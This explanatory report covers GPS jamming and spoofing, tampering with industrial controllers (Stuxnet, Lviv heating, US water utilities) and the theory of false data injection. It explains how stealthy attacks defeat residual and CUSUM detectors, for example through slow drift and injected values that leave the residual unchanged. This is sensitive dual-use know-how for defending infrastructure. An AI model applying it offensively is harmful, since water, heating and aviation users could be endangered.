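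Some drones did reach NATO territory. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that one hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May 2026 and exploded. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia; officials believed that drone was Ukrainian. The next day, a drone alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters and closed the airport. The drone that struck a Romanian apartment block on 29 May was Russian, so that strike is a separate case.

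It is often hard to establish why a drone strayed. A false signal may have misled it, jamming may have left it to navigate by motion sensors alone, whose errors build up, or something may have broken. Nobody has published flight data that would show what happened to the drones in Latvia and Estonia. Spoofing is a plausible explanation, since Kuliesius says the interference rises sharply during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia. But that timing would also fit an attempt to protect Russian targets, with no plan for where the drones would end up. Todd Humphreys, who researches satellite navigation at the University of Texas at Austin, considers interference from Kaliningrad more likely to be offensive, according to his Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025).

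When the interference peaks, online bus timetables in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda also stop working, because they rely on GPS to track the buses. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, analysts using flight-tracking data mapped disruption along almost all of NATO's eastern border.

### Interference with civil aircraft and ships

Military interference with satellite navigation also affects civil airliners, which are not its targets but fly over or near conflict zones, according to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers. The guide cites figures from OPSGROUP, an organisation of flight operators, showing that jamming and spoofing incidents worldwide rose from an average of 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day that August.

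The most detailed count comes from airlines' own reports. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025), which the airline industry's association presented at a meeting of the UN aviation agency ICAO, lists 36,253 reports from January 2023 to September 2024, or one for every 1,300 flights. Of these, 25,756 concerned jamming and 10,497 concerned spoofing. Spoofing reports rose by 375% and jamming reports by 58%, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). The number of reports per flight varied widely by region, with the most reports from the Middle East and Europe.

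Other counts measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. OPSGROUP estimated that 41,000 flights encountered spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024. Six European states told ICAO in 2025 that radio interference, including jamming, had affected almost 123,000 flights. In June 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put spoofing reports at an average of 900 a day worldwide, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference*. Estimates of affected flights will usually be higher than counts of reports, because some crews don't report interference and others may not notice it.

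Earlier aviation guidance offered no specific measures against spoofing because experts thought it was hard to carry out and easy to detect with normal procedures, according to ICAO's *Updates on GNSS RFI matters and its future management*. By 2024 ICAO was warning that spoofing often affects flight safety more than jamming does. A false position can spread through an aircraft's equipment, corrupting the location it broadcasts to others, disturbing systems that take their time from satellites, or disabling the system that warns pilots about high ground. Most modern airliners have other ways to navigate, so crews usually land safely, but with more work and fewer automatic protections.

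Ships face the same interference, and a ship's autopilot can follow a false position just as a drone's can. In August 2026, the crew of the cargo vessel Saturn reported losing the GPS signal for about 24 hours between Gdańsk and southern Gotland, with no sign of a false position. That month Denmark recorded its highest number of satellite navigation disruptions. In a joint statement, ICAO (2025) and the UN agencies for shipping and telecommunications had already expressed "grave concern" about jamming and spoofing.

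### The New Mexico air ambulance crash

On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. Nothing investigators have found so far indicates that the aircraft received a false position, so the crash is evidence about the loss of GPS positions.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives this sequence of events in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The plane left Roswell at about 11:52 p.m. to collect a patient from Ruidoso. Shortly after midnight, the controller told the crew they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. They replied that they were correcting it, had lost GPS and needed a heading. Three other aircraft in the area also reported losing GPS. At about 12:05 a.m. a supervisor asked the military to stop jamming, and within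 three minutes the plane's tracking data had returned to normal.

At 12:08 the crew said they could see Ruidoso and could continue visually. The controller cleared them to do so, and about two minutes later the supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. The Capitan Mountains lay between the plane and the airport. The plane descended towards the airport and struck the ground at about 9,950 feet, on a clear but moonless night.

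Investigators have not determined the cause and expect to publish their final report in 2027. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes jamming as a factor in the crash, which goes further than the preliminary report. Retired airline pilot John Cox told Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, that losing GPS should not bring down an aircraft and that something else must have been involved. The crew's briefing material warned of the jamming and listed the airport's automatic weather station as out of service. AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* explains that neither of the airport's instrument approaches was authorised without a local pressure reading.

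Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, thinks the air ambulance probably flew into jamming meant to protect civil aircraft. He says some tests there use spoofing, and the Army surrounds the range with jammers so that the false signals cannot mislead aircraft outside it. If he is right, the Army judged that having no satellite position was safer for passing aircraft than having a wrong one. That is reasonable if the crew has another reliable way to navigate, but it leaves them with fewer ways to check where they are.

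### Signal authentication

Unlike the heat a thermometer measures, a satellite signal can carry a cryptographic code that helps receivers detect imitations. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, began offering such a service to the public on 24 July 2025, according to EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations* (2025). The service, called OSNMA, lets a receiver check that the navigation message, including the satellite's stated position, is genuine. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* describes it as the first of its kind on any satellite navigation system, and compatible receivers are on sale.

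OSNMA, Galileo's authentication service, protects the navigation message but not the signal's time of arrival, and a receiver uses both to calculate its position. An attacker can therefore rebroadcast a genuine signal with a delay, which changes the measured range without altering the message. Each microsecond of delay adds about 300 metres to that range.

A second Galileo service, still in development, addresses this. *Testing Galileo SAS with Encrypted Signal in Space* explains that the Signal Authentication Service encrypts the spreading code, the rapid pattern that a receiver uses to time the signal's arrival, so a forger cannot generate the pattern without the key. EUSPA's *Beyond OSNMA* outlines how the receiver checks the signal. It downloads encrypted reference patterns in advance and records a few hundredths of a second of the signal. It then waits for the satellite to release a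 key that decrypts the reference patterns, and checks whether they match the recording. On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers at Jammertest used it to calculate their position for the first time.

A fast-moving machine may need another safeguard during the delay before each check. Rebroadcast signals also remain a problem, although receivers can look for them because they must arrive later than the originals. No form of authentication prevents jamming.

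Adoption will take years in aviation. Humphreys says slow FAA certification leaves civil aircraft with receivers based on technology more than a decade old. Many of these receivers rely heavily on a single GPS frequency, so they cannot check its signals against those on other frequencies or from Galileo.

### Antennas, motion sensors and landmarks

Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofing transmitter sends all its false signals from one direction, often near the horizon. An antenna made of several small elements can compare when a signal reaches each of them, work out where it came from and reduce reception from that direction. This helps against both jamming and spoofing. Russia fits such antennas to many of its weapons. Spoofing these antennas used to require more transmitting stations than each antenna had elements, but newer designs overcame that approach. Alkhimyk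 says Lima now succeeds by keeping the antennas from recognising where the false signals come from. If so, these antennas make an attack harder but do not rule it out. *NATO tests sensor to counter GPS jamming* (Schmidt, 2026) reports that NATO used a Finnish patrol ship and a helicopter in July 2026 to test a jam-resistant antenna and a sensor that locates interference.

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. It uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to track how a vehicle has moved from a known starting point. If the satellite position suddenly jumps to Peru but the accelerometers have measured no such journey, software can reject the jump. The weakness is that small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error $a$ produces a position error of

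$$\tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

after time $t$. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, amounts to 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A false position that moves slowly enough can stay within this margin. Better sensors narrow it, but they cost more and weigh more than a small drone may be able to carry.

A pilot can limit the drift by comparing the map with a river or a road, and a drone can do so by matching its camera's view with stored images. The drone may have nothing to match in darkness, in cloud or over open sea. The U.S. Department of the Interior advises crews who suspect interference to check their position with visual cues and non-satellite navigation aids, then ask air traffic control for help. Self-driving cars combine satellite positions with data from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

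### Detecting spoofing from a drone's movement

Researchers at East Texas A&M University tested whether AI could detect spoofing without examining the satellite signal. Their models used how fast a drone moved, in which direction and for how long to find patterns that suggested its reported position was wrong. The data came from 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, and others gave it false coordinates that changed over time.

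The researchers compared eight models, testing them on 22 complete flights kept out of training. Neighbouring readings from one flight are very similar, so a model that had seen some of them in training could score well on the rest without having learned anything general. The best models had already been trained on large collections of other data recorded over time. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5% with only ten consecutive readings. The score combines the share of abnormal sequences a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct.

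The 97.5% score does not show how many alerts would be correct in everyday use, because more than half the flights in the study involved spoofing, whereas most drones rarely encounter it. A detector that checked a normal flight once a second and wrongly raised an alarm 1% of the time would produce 36 false alarms an hour, and an operator would soon start to ignore them. The held-out flights also came from the same dataset as the training flights, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform on other types of drone or against an attacker who moves the false position slowly to avoid detection. The models have so far analysed only recorded flights. Harrison reports that the next step is to run the checks while a drone is in the air, and that the wider project is also studying how a drone could estimate its position when it can no longer rely on satellite signals.

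## Altered readings and instructions in water, heating and industrial plants

A drone's autopilot still works when it receives a false satellite position. In a water or heating plant, an intruder who gets into the controller can falsify readings and also change how the controller responds to them, when it raises an alarm and what the staff see on their screens.

### How a PLC turns readings into commands

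Consider a PLC that keeps the water in a town's storage tank between 2 and 4 metres deep. It repeats a short cycle, often many times a second. It copies the latest sensor readings into its memory, runs its program from top to bottom and sends the resulting commands to the pump. Engineers often write such programs in ladder logic, a graphical language modelled on wiring diagrams, in which each rung of the ladder holds a rule. The rule for the pump might be

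$$u_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_k < 2 \\ 0 & \text{if } y_k > 4 \\ u_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y_k$ is the level reading in metres and $u_k$ is the command to the pump, 1 for on and 0 for off. Between the two limits, the pump stays in its current state so that it does not switch on and off too often. Other rungs might sound an alarm at 4.5 metres and shut off the pump a little above that. The operator display takes its numbers from the PLC's memory.

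An intruder can alter the readings, the logic, the alarms or the display, and each change has a different result.

| What the intruder alters | What happens at the tank | What the staff see |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | The program receives 3 metres, whatever the true level. A running pump never stops and the tank overflows. A stopped pump never starts and the tank runs dry. | A steady 3 metres and no alarm |
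| Logic | The program receives the true level, but a new rule keeps the pump on above 4 metres. | A rising level, then an alarm |
| Alarms | The pump follows its normal rule. If it later sticks on, no alarm sounds. | The true level, if somebody looks |
| Displays | The program and the pump work correctly. | A false level, which may lead someone to switch the pump by hand |

Combined changes are more dangerous than any single change. If an intruder altered only a pump rule, the high-level alarm would alert staff. If the intruder also disabled the alarm, staff would depend on someone looking at the screen. If the screen also showed a false tank level, they would depend on someone walking past the tank.

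One intruder can often make all these changes because in a small plant a single PLC may hold the readings, run the rules, trigger the alarms and supply the display. Engineers maintain it with the manufacturer's programming software. If the PLC does not check who is connecting, anyone who connects with that software can do what the engineers can. Through the PLC, an intruder can control only the equipment wired to it. If it only monitors a tank, the intruder can mislead the staff but cannot run a pump.

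### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that a Belarusian security company discovered in June 2010, is the first well-documented case of attackers damaging machinery while replayed recordings of normal readings hid what they were doing. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. The plant's programmable logic controllers (PLCs) were not connected to the internet, so the software spread through Windows computers and USB sticks until it reached a computer that engineers used to program them.

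Ralph Langner, a German control-system security specialist, analysed two versions of the attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The older one interfered with the system that protects the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build. Both the operators and the plant's own control program received the old readings, so the program, though still working correctly, responded to a pressure that no longer existed.

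In this version, the attackers altered the logic, and the new logic supplied false readings. They did not need to tamper with the alarms or displays separately, because both used the same readings.

The newer version sometimes drove the centrifuges too fast and at other times slowed them almost to a stop. Each attack lasted less than an hour, with weeks of normal running in between. According to Langner, the malware suspended the normal control program during an attack, so the operators' screens kept showing the last normal speed.

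The evidence that Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges is circumstantial but fairly strong. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from UN inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran's president said in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. But centrifuges of this type also often broke down for other reasons, and Iran published no analysis of the failures, so nobody outside the country can say how many Stuxnet destroyed.

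A replay attack requires little knowledge of a plant, but damaging the centrifuges at Natanz required detailed knowledge of how they were arranged, which valves mattered and how much strain their rotors could take.

### The Lviv heating attack

The attack on Lviv's district heating in January 2024 was much simpler. Dragos, an American industrial security company, published the main technical account that July, using information from a cybersecurity centre in Ukraine's security service.

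The intruders probably got in nine months earlier, in April 2023, through a router that faced the internet. Nothing separated the router from the heating controllers, so anyone who controlled the router could send commands to the controllers. Over the following months, the intruders collected passwords. On 22 January 2024 they connected again and replaced the controllers' built-in software with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the staff relied on.

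They also sent the controllers commands that made them report hot water when the water was cold. The system therefore stopped heating, and cold water ran through the radiators of more than 600 apartment buildings in below-freezing weather. Repairs took almost two days.

This attack resembles the cold room example at the start of the report, but on the scale of a city. The attackers altered the readings, and the heating rule acted on them as designed. The older software had removed the staff's view of the controllers, so their problem was a missing display more than a false one. The missing view was a clue that something was wrong, but staff still had to find the cause and restore each affected controller.

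The accounts differ in some respects. The mayor and the utility, Lvivteploenergo, at first reported a fault affecting heating and hot water in the city's Sykhiv district. They said they suspected outside interference but did not explain how it worked. The figure of 600 buildings and the account of false measurements come from Dragos.

Dragos also linked the attack to FrostyGoop, a program it had found in April 2024 that can read and change values in heating controllers. It based that link largely on what the Ukrainian agency told it. Dragos did not blame any government, although it noted connections from internet addresses in Moscow. *Wired*'s headline, however, called the malware Russia-linked.

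### A dam valve in Norway

An intruder who can give a machine a direct order may not need to falsify anything. On 7 April 2025, someone opened a valve at a small dam on Lake Risevatnet in western Norway, and it stayed fully open for about four hours before the staff noticed. The Norwegian trade magazine Energiteknikk reported that the flow rose by 497 litres a second above the required minimum. Over four hours, that comes to

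$$497 \times 4 \times 3{,}600 \approx 7.2 \text{ million litres}$$

or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. The water did no damage because the riverbed below the dam could carry about 20,000 litres a second.

The intruder had reached a control panel that was open to the internet and had a weak password. The readings, logic, alarms and display were unchanged, and the valve received a properly formed command from an authorized panel. In August 2025, the head of Norway's security service, Beate Gangås, attributed the incident to pro-Russian hackers. Russia's embassy in Oslo rejected the accusation.

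### Altered programs in American plants, 2026

The 2026 American campaign was as easy to carry out as the Norwegian attack, and the intruders hid their actions to some extent, as Stuxnet did. They connected to PLCs over the internet with the manufacturers' own programming software and changed the programs that ran the machinery.

A similar campaign had begun in November 2023. According to an earlier FBI advisory, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, left an image on Israeli-made controllers declaring all equipment made in Israel a legal target. The intruders compromised at least 75 devices and also replaced valid control logic with their own, although the attacks looked like vandalism and some later accounts treat them that way.

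The FBI and six other US agencies published advisory AA26-097A about the new campaign on 7 April 2026 and updated it on 22 July. They had been finding disrupted PLCs since at least March in local government facilities, water and wastewater systems, and the energy sector. The April version described manipulated displays and interference with project files. The July update added the more serious finding that the changes had disabled shutdown and alarm logic.

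The intruders copied project files that contained each plant's own rules, including its safe limits, so unlike Stuxnet's developers, they did not have to work those out from scratch.

They then made changes, some of them in reusable modules, which are blocks of logic that a program can call in many places. If a waterworks uses one such block for all its pumps, a single alteration affects every pump. The alteration is also easy to miss, because an engineer reading the main program may see only the block's name.

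The advisory therefore reports altered logic, alarms and displays, but not false sensor readings. In such a plant, a mechanical gauge on the pipe would still show the true pressure while the control room screen showed something else. Staff could discover the deception by comparing the two, but only if they had a reason to check the gauge.

The loss of the shutdown and alarm functions matters even if the intruders do nothing more. If they remove the high-level alarm from the tank's program and leave, the pump may work normally for months. If a relay then sticks and the pump keeps running, this ordinary fault can cause a flood because no alarm prompts a call to an engineer.

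It is less clear how much harm the campaign did. The agencies describe no explosion, injury or poisoning. They say that "a few cases" led to operational disruption and financial loss. The advisory's detailed example of a program that overrode safe operating limits comes from one American site. The agencies do not name the site or say what happened to the machinery there.

### The July attacks on water systems

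In late July 2026, a coordinated intrusion knocked out controllers at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a public warning dated 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the FBI and the EPA, the US environmental regulator, said utilities in at least seven states had reported similar incidents since 27 July. Later press reports put the number of states at 12, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

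That headline overstates what CISA said. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes the agency as saying "over 100 internet-exposed systems". One utility can own several exposed systems, so the number of utilities may be lower. CISA also counted systems that attackers had targeted, and they may not have disrupted all of them. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the figure came with guidance CISA published on 21 August.

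Most of these attacks were cruder than those in the joint advisory. Besides changing passwords, the intruders changed the controllers' network addresses, which cut staff off from the equipment. This resembles jamming more than spoofing, because the operators knew they had lost their view of the plant. However, at least one organisation found altered ladder logic programs at several of its sites.

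The attacks still had physical effects. Utilities reported lost water pressure and flooding to the FBI. CISA warned that the attackers were targeting water suppliers of all sizes.

Losing pressure in a water main is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep in through cracks. Normally, the pressure keeps it out by pushing water outward. Utilities may issue boil-water notices as a precaution before testing the water, so the notices that followed the attacks show only that contamination was possible.

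The warning does not explain how a locked controller led to a flood. A pump may have kept running after its PLC lost contact with the sensor in a distant tank. How serious the failure was depended on what the PLC did, which model it was and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. A utility that had lost only a monitoring PLC could send someone to read the gauges, while one that had lost control of its pumps had to operate them manually.

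Contractors may have unintentionally helped the attacks spread. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar networks that outside companies had set up. If neighbouring small towns hire the same installer, a weakness in the installer's usual design can give an intruder access to all of them.

### The case for Iranian involvement

The seven agencies that issued the joint advisory say a group affiliated with Iran is responsible for the campaign that began by March. They think it escalated in response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. Their assessment is credible because they worked with the victims and saw the altered files. But the public version of the advisory lists the servers the attackers used without giving evidence that links them to Iran.

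The advisory does not name CyberAv3ngers as the culprit, but describes the group's earlier attacks as similar activity. The security company Palo Alto Networks does name the group. In *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November, the company's Unit 42 research team blames CyberAv3ngers for a sustained campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain.

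Unit 42 worked with the security team of Siemens, one of the manufacturers whose controllers the attackers targeted, and found that the group had moved from putting conspicuous messages on operator displays to manipulating safety controls. The attackers relied on programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and other equipment that anyone could reach from the internet. Through this equipment, they could change control logic, alarms and other functions.

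IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises Unit 42's finding that the group spent 18 months setting up and rotating rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software. It had rented some of them more than two years before the April advisory. The attackers probably used the same software as legitimate engineers, so their traffic could pass for routine maintenance and a malware scan would not have detected them.

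ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports that on one day in November 2025, the servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations, spread out to avoid triggering the usual alerts. In March 2026 they exchanged messages with industrial equipment on American state government and university networks. Siemens found no previously unknown flaw in its products, and the attackers used controllers that their owners had left open.

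Unit 42's work strengthens the case but is only partly independent of the government's work. Of the 21 server addresses in the joint advisory, 18 also appear in Unit 42's list, as reproduced by ThreatRoundup. The two groups of investigators were clearly tracking the same attackers, and one may have started from the other's list. Unit 42 cites CISA for the claim that intruders rewrote safety logic, so it does not independently confirm it. According to ThreatRoundup, Unit 42 does not report that any water became unsafe to drink.

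The evidence about who carried out the late July attacks is weaker. Neither the FBI and EPA warning nor CISA's alert names a country. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* that a memo circulated in the water industry mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that Iran was behind the Minnesota attack. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still called the attribution uncertain on 27 August. Most of the July intruders also used a different method, locking operators out instead of quietly rewriting their programs. The same group may have changed its approach, or others may have noticed how many controllers were exposed.

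Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, reports that American sanctions that August covered at least six men whom the US Treasury accuses of hacking for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. CyberAv3ngers belongs to the Revolutionary Guard, a separate organisation, so the sanctions do not settle the matter.

Similar attacks have hit food storage. In October 2026, intruders tampered with the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and forced the units to heat and defrost continuously, apparently to spoil the food. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) also links this attack to CyberAv3ngers. A refrigerator has to warm its coils from time to time to melt the ice on them, and the attack did harm by keeping that normal function running.

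### What changes when a plant adds AI

No published account of these cases describes a learned model in the plant's control loop. In Lviv and Natanz the attackers manipulated controllers that followed rules engineers had written, and in the American plants they misled operators who were looking at ordinary screens. A plant that adds AI keeps all of these weaknesses unless it also changes how its controllers, networks and displays work.

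A model that advises the staff often learns from the plant's stored records, which may come from the same PLC memory as the operator display. If an intruder replaces a rising tank level in that memory with a steady 3 metres, the display and the model both receive the false reading. The model may then report that all is normal, which would seem to confirm what the display shows.

A model can help if some of its data comes from a source the intruder has not altered. For example, an electricity meter might show that the pump has been running all night, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged level reading. The next section explains how such a comparison works and how an attacker may get around it.

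Altered instructions would also be harder to check if the controller contained a learned model. The joint advisory tells plants to compare the program running on each PLC with a copy they know to be good, partly by eye. An engineer can read ladder logic and see that a rule has stopped the shutdown from working. A neural network stores its behaviour in thousands or millions of numbers, so software can still detect that someone has changed the file, but the engineer cannot easily tell what the change will do.

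False data and altered logic can also remain after the intrusion ends. The agencies warn plants to check their backups before restoring them, because a backup may contain the attacker's logic. Training data needs the same check, because if a model learns from months of records that include false readings, cleaning the PLC will not correct the model.

Attackers have also begun using AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks by people who combine automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones, had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Neither warning links AI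 to the altered PLC programs described here.

The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For a small waterworks, speed and cost may matter more than novelty, because its best protection may have been that few people would bother to look for its one exposed controller. Automated searches make that much less work.

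## Why a deceived controller keeps acting without an alarm

Intruders disabled the alarms in the American plants, but a controller can act on a false reading without raising an alarm even when nobody has changed its program. Part of the reason is feedback, in which the controller constantly corrects the process to keep it at its setpoint.

As in the cold room, a constant bias in the reading leaves the process off target by the same amount. If the sensor in a hot-water tank with a setpoint of 70 degrees suddenly starts reading 15 degrees too high, the display jumps to 85 and the controller cuts the heat until the display shows 70 again, when the water is actually at 55 degrees. Under British safety guidance, hot water should be stored at 60 degrees or more to control Legionella bacteria, so the tank may have become a health risk while its display looks normal.

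Many controllers go on correcting until the error in the reading is gone. At each step they add a share of the remaining error to their last command:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + K\,(T_{\text{set}} - y_k)$$

Here $u$ is the command to the heater, $y$ is the reading, $T_{\text{set}}$ is the setpoint and $K$ determines how strongly the controller reacts. Whatever the value of $K$, the command stops changing only when the reading equals the setpoint, so better tuning would only bring the water to the wrong temperature sooner.

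A sudden jump in the reading to 85 might set off a high-temperature alarm. But if the bias grew by 0.1 degrees a minute, it would take two and a half hours to reach 15 degrees, and the controller would cancel each small increase. The display would stay close to 70, and any alarm connected to the same sensor would not go off.

Feedback protects a process against false commands as long as the sensor reading is true. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues simulated a power grid whose frequency should stay at 60 Hz. When the attacker altered the commands, a controller that accumulated past errors brought the frequency back to 60 Hz after a temporary deviation, while a simpler one that did not accumulate them left it off target. When the attacker falsified the frequency reading, both controllers ended up with the same long-term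 error.

The heater's energy use can still reveal the false reading, but only if somebody compares it with the temperature on the display. The hot-water tank loses heat roughly in proportion to how much warmer the water is than the room. In a room at 20 degrees, water at the displayed 70 degrees would be 50 degrees warmer, but the actual water, at 55, is only 35 degrees warmer. The heater therefore uses about 30% less energy than it should for the displayed temperature.

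### Residuals and false data injection

Software can make such comparisons continuously. The usual approach is to model how the readings normally behave and look for departures from the model. *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018) reviews it.

When a system has more sensors than unknown quantities, the readings can also check one another. A state estimator assumes that

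$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ is the list of measurements, $x$ is the true condition of the system and $e$ stands for small measurement errors. The matrix $H$ gives the reading that each sensor should produce for any given condition. The software finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits all the measurements best, then calculates the residual

$$r = z - H\hat{x}$$

and raises an alarm if the overall size of the residual, $\lVert r \rVert$, exceeds a threshold. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

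Suppose the water in a tank is 2.0 metres deep and three equally accurate gauges measure it. All three should show the same number, so the best estimate is their average. An attacker now adds 0.5 metres to some of the readings.

| Gauge readings (m) | Estimated depth (m) | Size of residual (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2.5, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.17 | 0.41 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.0 | 2.33 | 0.41 |
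| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.50 | 0 |

If one of the three gauges is false, it disagrees with the other two, and the large residual reveals it. If two are false, the residual is equally large, but the true gauge is now the one that disagrees. An operator who discards the reading that fits worst is then left with two false gauges that agree on 2.5 metres. If all three are false, the estimate is wrong by half a metre and no alarm sounds.

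Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that this weakness is general. Suppose the attacker adds a set of false values $a$ to the measurements, and $a = Hc$ for some list of numbers $c$. The false values then match exactly what the sensors would have shown if the condition of the system had changed by $c$. The estimator duly shifts its estimate from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

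$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the same as before. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual. In the tank, $c$ is 0.5 metres and $a$ is 0.5 metres on every gauge.

The longer 2011 version of the paper by Liu and colleagues also shows that, with $m$ meters and $n$ unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters can always find false values that leave the residual unchanged. For three gauges and one depth, that means all three gauges, which agrees with the table.

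A well-chosen attack on a power grid may need to alter only a small share of its meters. In the largest of the standard test grids simulated, which had 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to alter only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity. Each meter measures nearby conditions, so the attacker has to make only the surrounding meters agree with a false change.

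Those 10 meters would be hard to take over because many are in protected substations. The attacker also needs to know $H$, which depends on how the grid's lines are connected at that moment. Maintenance and breakdowns often change the connections, and normally only the control centre has an up-to-date map. The proof also relies on a simplified, linear model of power flow that becomes inaccurate in large grids. Liu and colleagues add that a false estimate does not operate any equipment by itself in a typical grid, because control-room staff decide how to respond, and experienced staff may notice something is wrong.

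### Alarm thresholds and slow drift

Real gauges never agree exactly, so even honest readings leave a small residual. Suppose the random error of each of the three gauges has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 centimetres and follows the usual bell curve. The chance that a single check of honest readings exceeds a threshold $\tau$ is then

$$P = e^{-\tau^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

A threshold of 6.1 centimetres gives a false alarm in about 1% of checks. If the software checks once a minute, that is about 14 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 8.6 centimetres cuts them to about one a week, but lets an attacker falsify one gauge by about 10 centimetres instead of 7 before the alarm sounds. In this tank the extra 3 centimetres or so matter little, because the other two gauges keep the estimate within a few centimetres of the true value.

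A tank with only one gauge is easier to deceive because the software has to judge each new reading against a prediction. Suppose the water should be still, and the detector takes a reading every minute, predicts that it will equal the one before and tolerates a difference of 0.05 metres. A false drift of 0.02 metres a minute never sets it off. Each false reading becomes the basis for the next prediction, so after an hour the gauge is wrong by

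$$60 \times 0.02 = 1.2 \text{ metres}$$

A cumulative test adds up small differences that a single-reading test would ignore. A common version, known as CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta)$$

At each step, the total rises by the size of the residual and falls by a fixed allowance $\delta$, but never drops below zero. Suppose the allowance is 0.01 metres and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 0.05. A drift of 0.02 metres a minute then adds 0.01 to the total each minute, so the alarm sounds after six minutes, when the gauge is wrong by 0.12 metres.

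The attacker can slow the drift to 0.01 metres a minute. The total then stays at zero, and the gauge is wrong by 0.6 metres after an hour. A smaller allowance would force the attacker to use an even slower drift, but the allowance has to be larger than the average residual in normal operation. Otherwise the total would climb until it triggered an alarm even without an attack.

Some newer methods offer guarantees about both false alarms and missed attacks. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) give a formula for a threshold that keeps false alarms rare without full knowledge of the random disturbances. They also prove that the method seldom misses an attack above a certain strength. A weaker attack sustained over a long time could still go undetected, and the false-alarm guarantee covers only attackers who interfere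 intermittently. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as a CUSUM test.

### Replay and covert attacks

Replayed readings can pass a residual check because they are real measurements from an earlier time. If the hot-water tank was steady at 70 degrees when the attacker recorded them, they have the right average and the right amount of random variation, and they fit the commands the controller is sending now.

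The deception works only while nothing else changes. If an operator lowers the setpoint to 65 and the reading stays at 70 while the heater is off, the replayed recording no longer fits. Defenders can cause such a mismatch by adding small random changes to the commands, a method known as watermarking. Replay is also harder to hide in a machine that is always moving. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) reports tests in which two detectors for vehicle networks caught about 88% and 98% of replayed samples.

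In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and removes the effect of the change from the readings. If $G$ stands for the way the plant turns commands into readings, a false command $a$ added to the controller's command $u$ produces

$$G(u + a) = Gu + Ga$$

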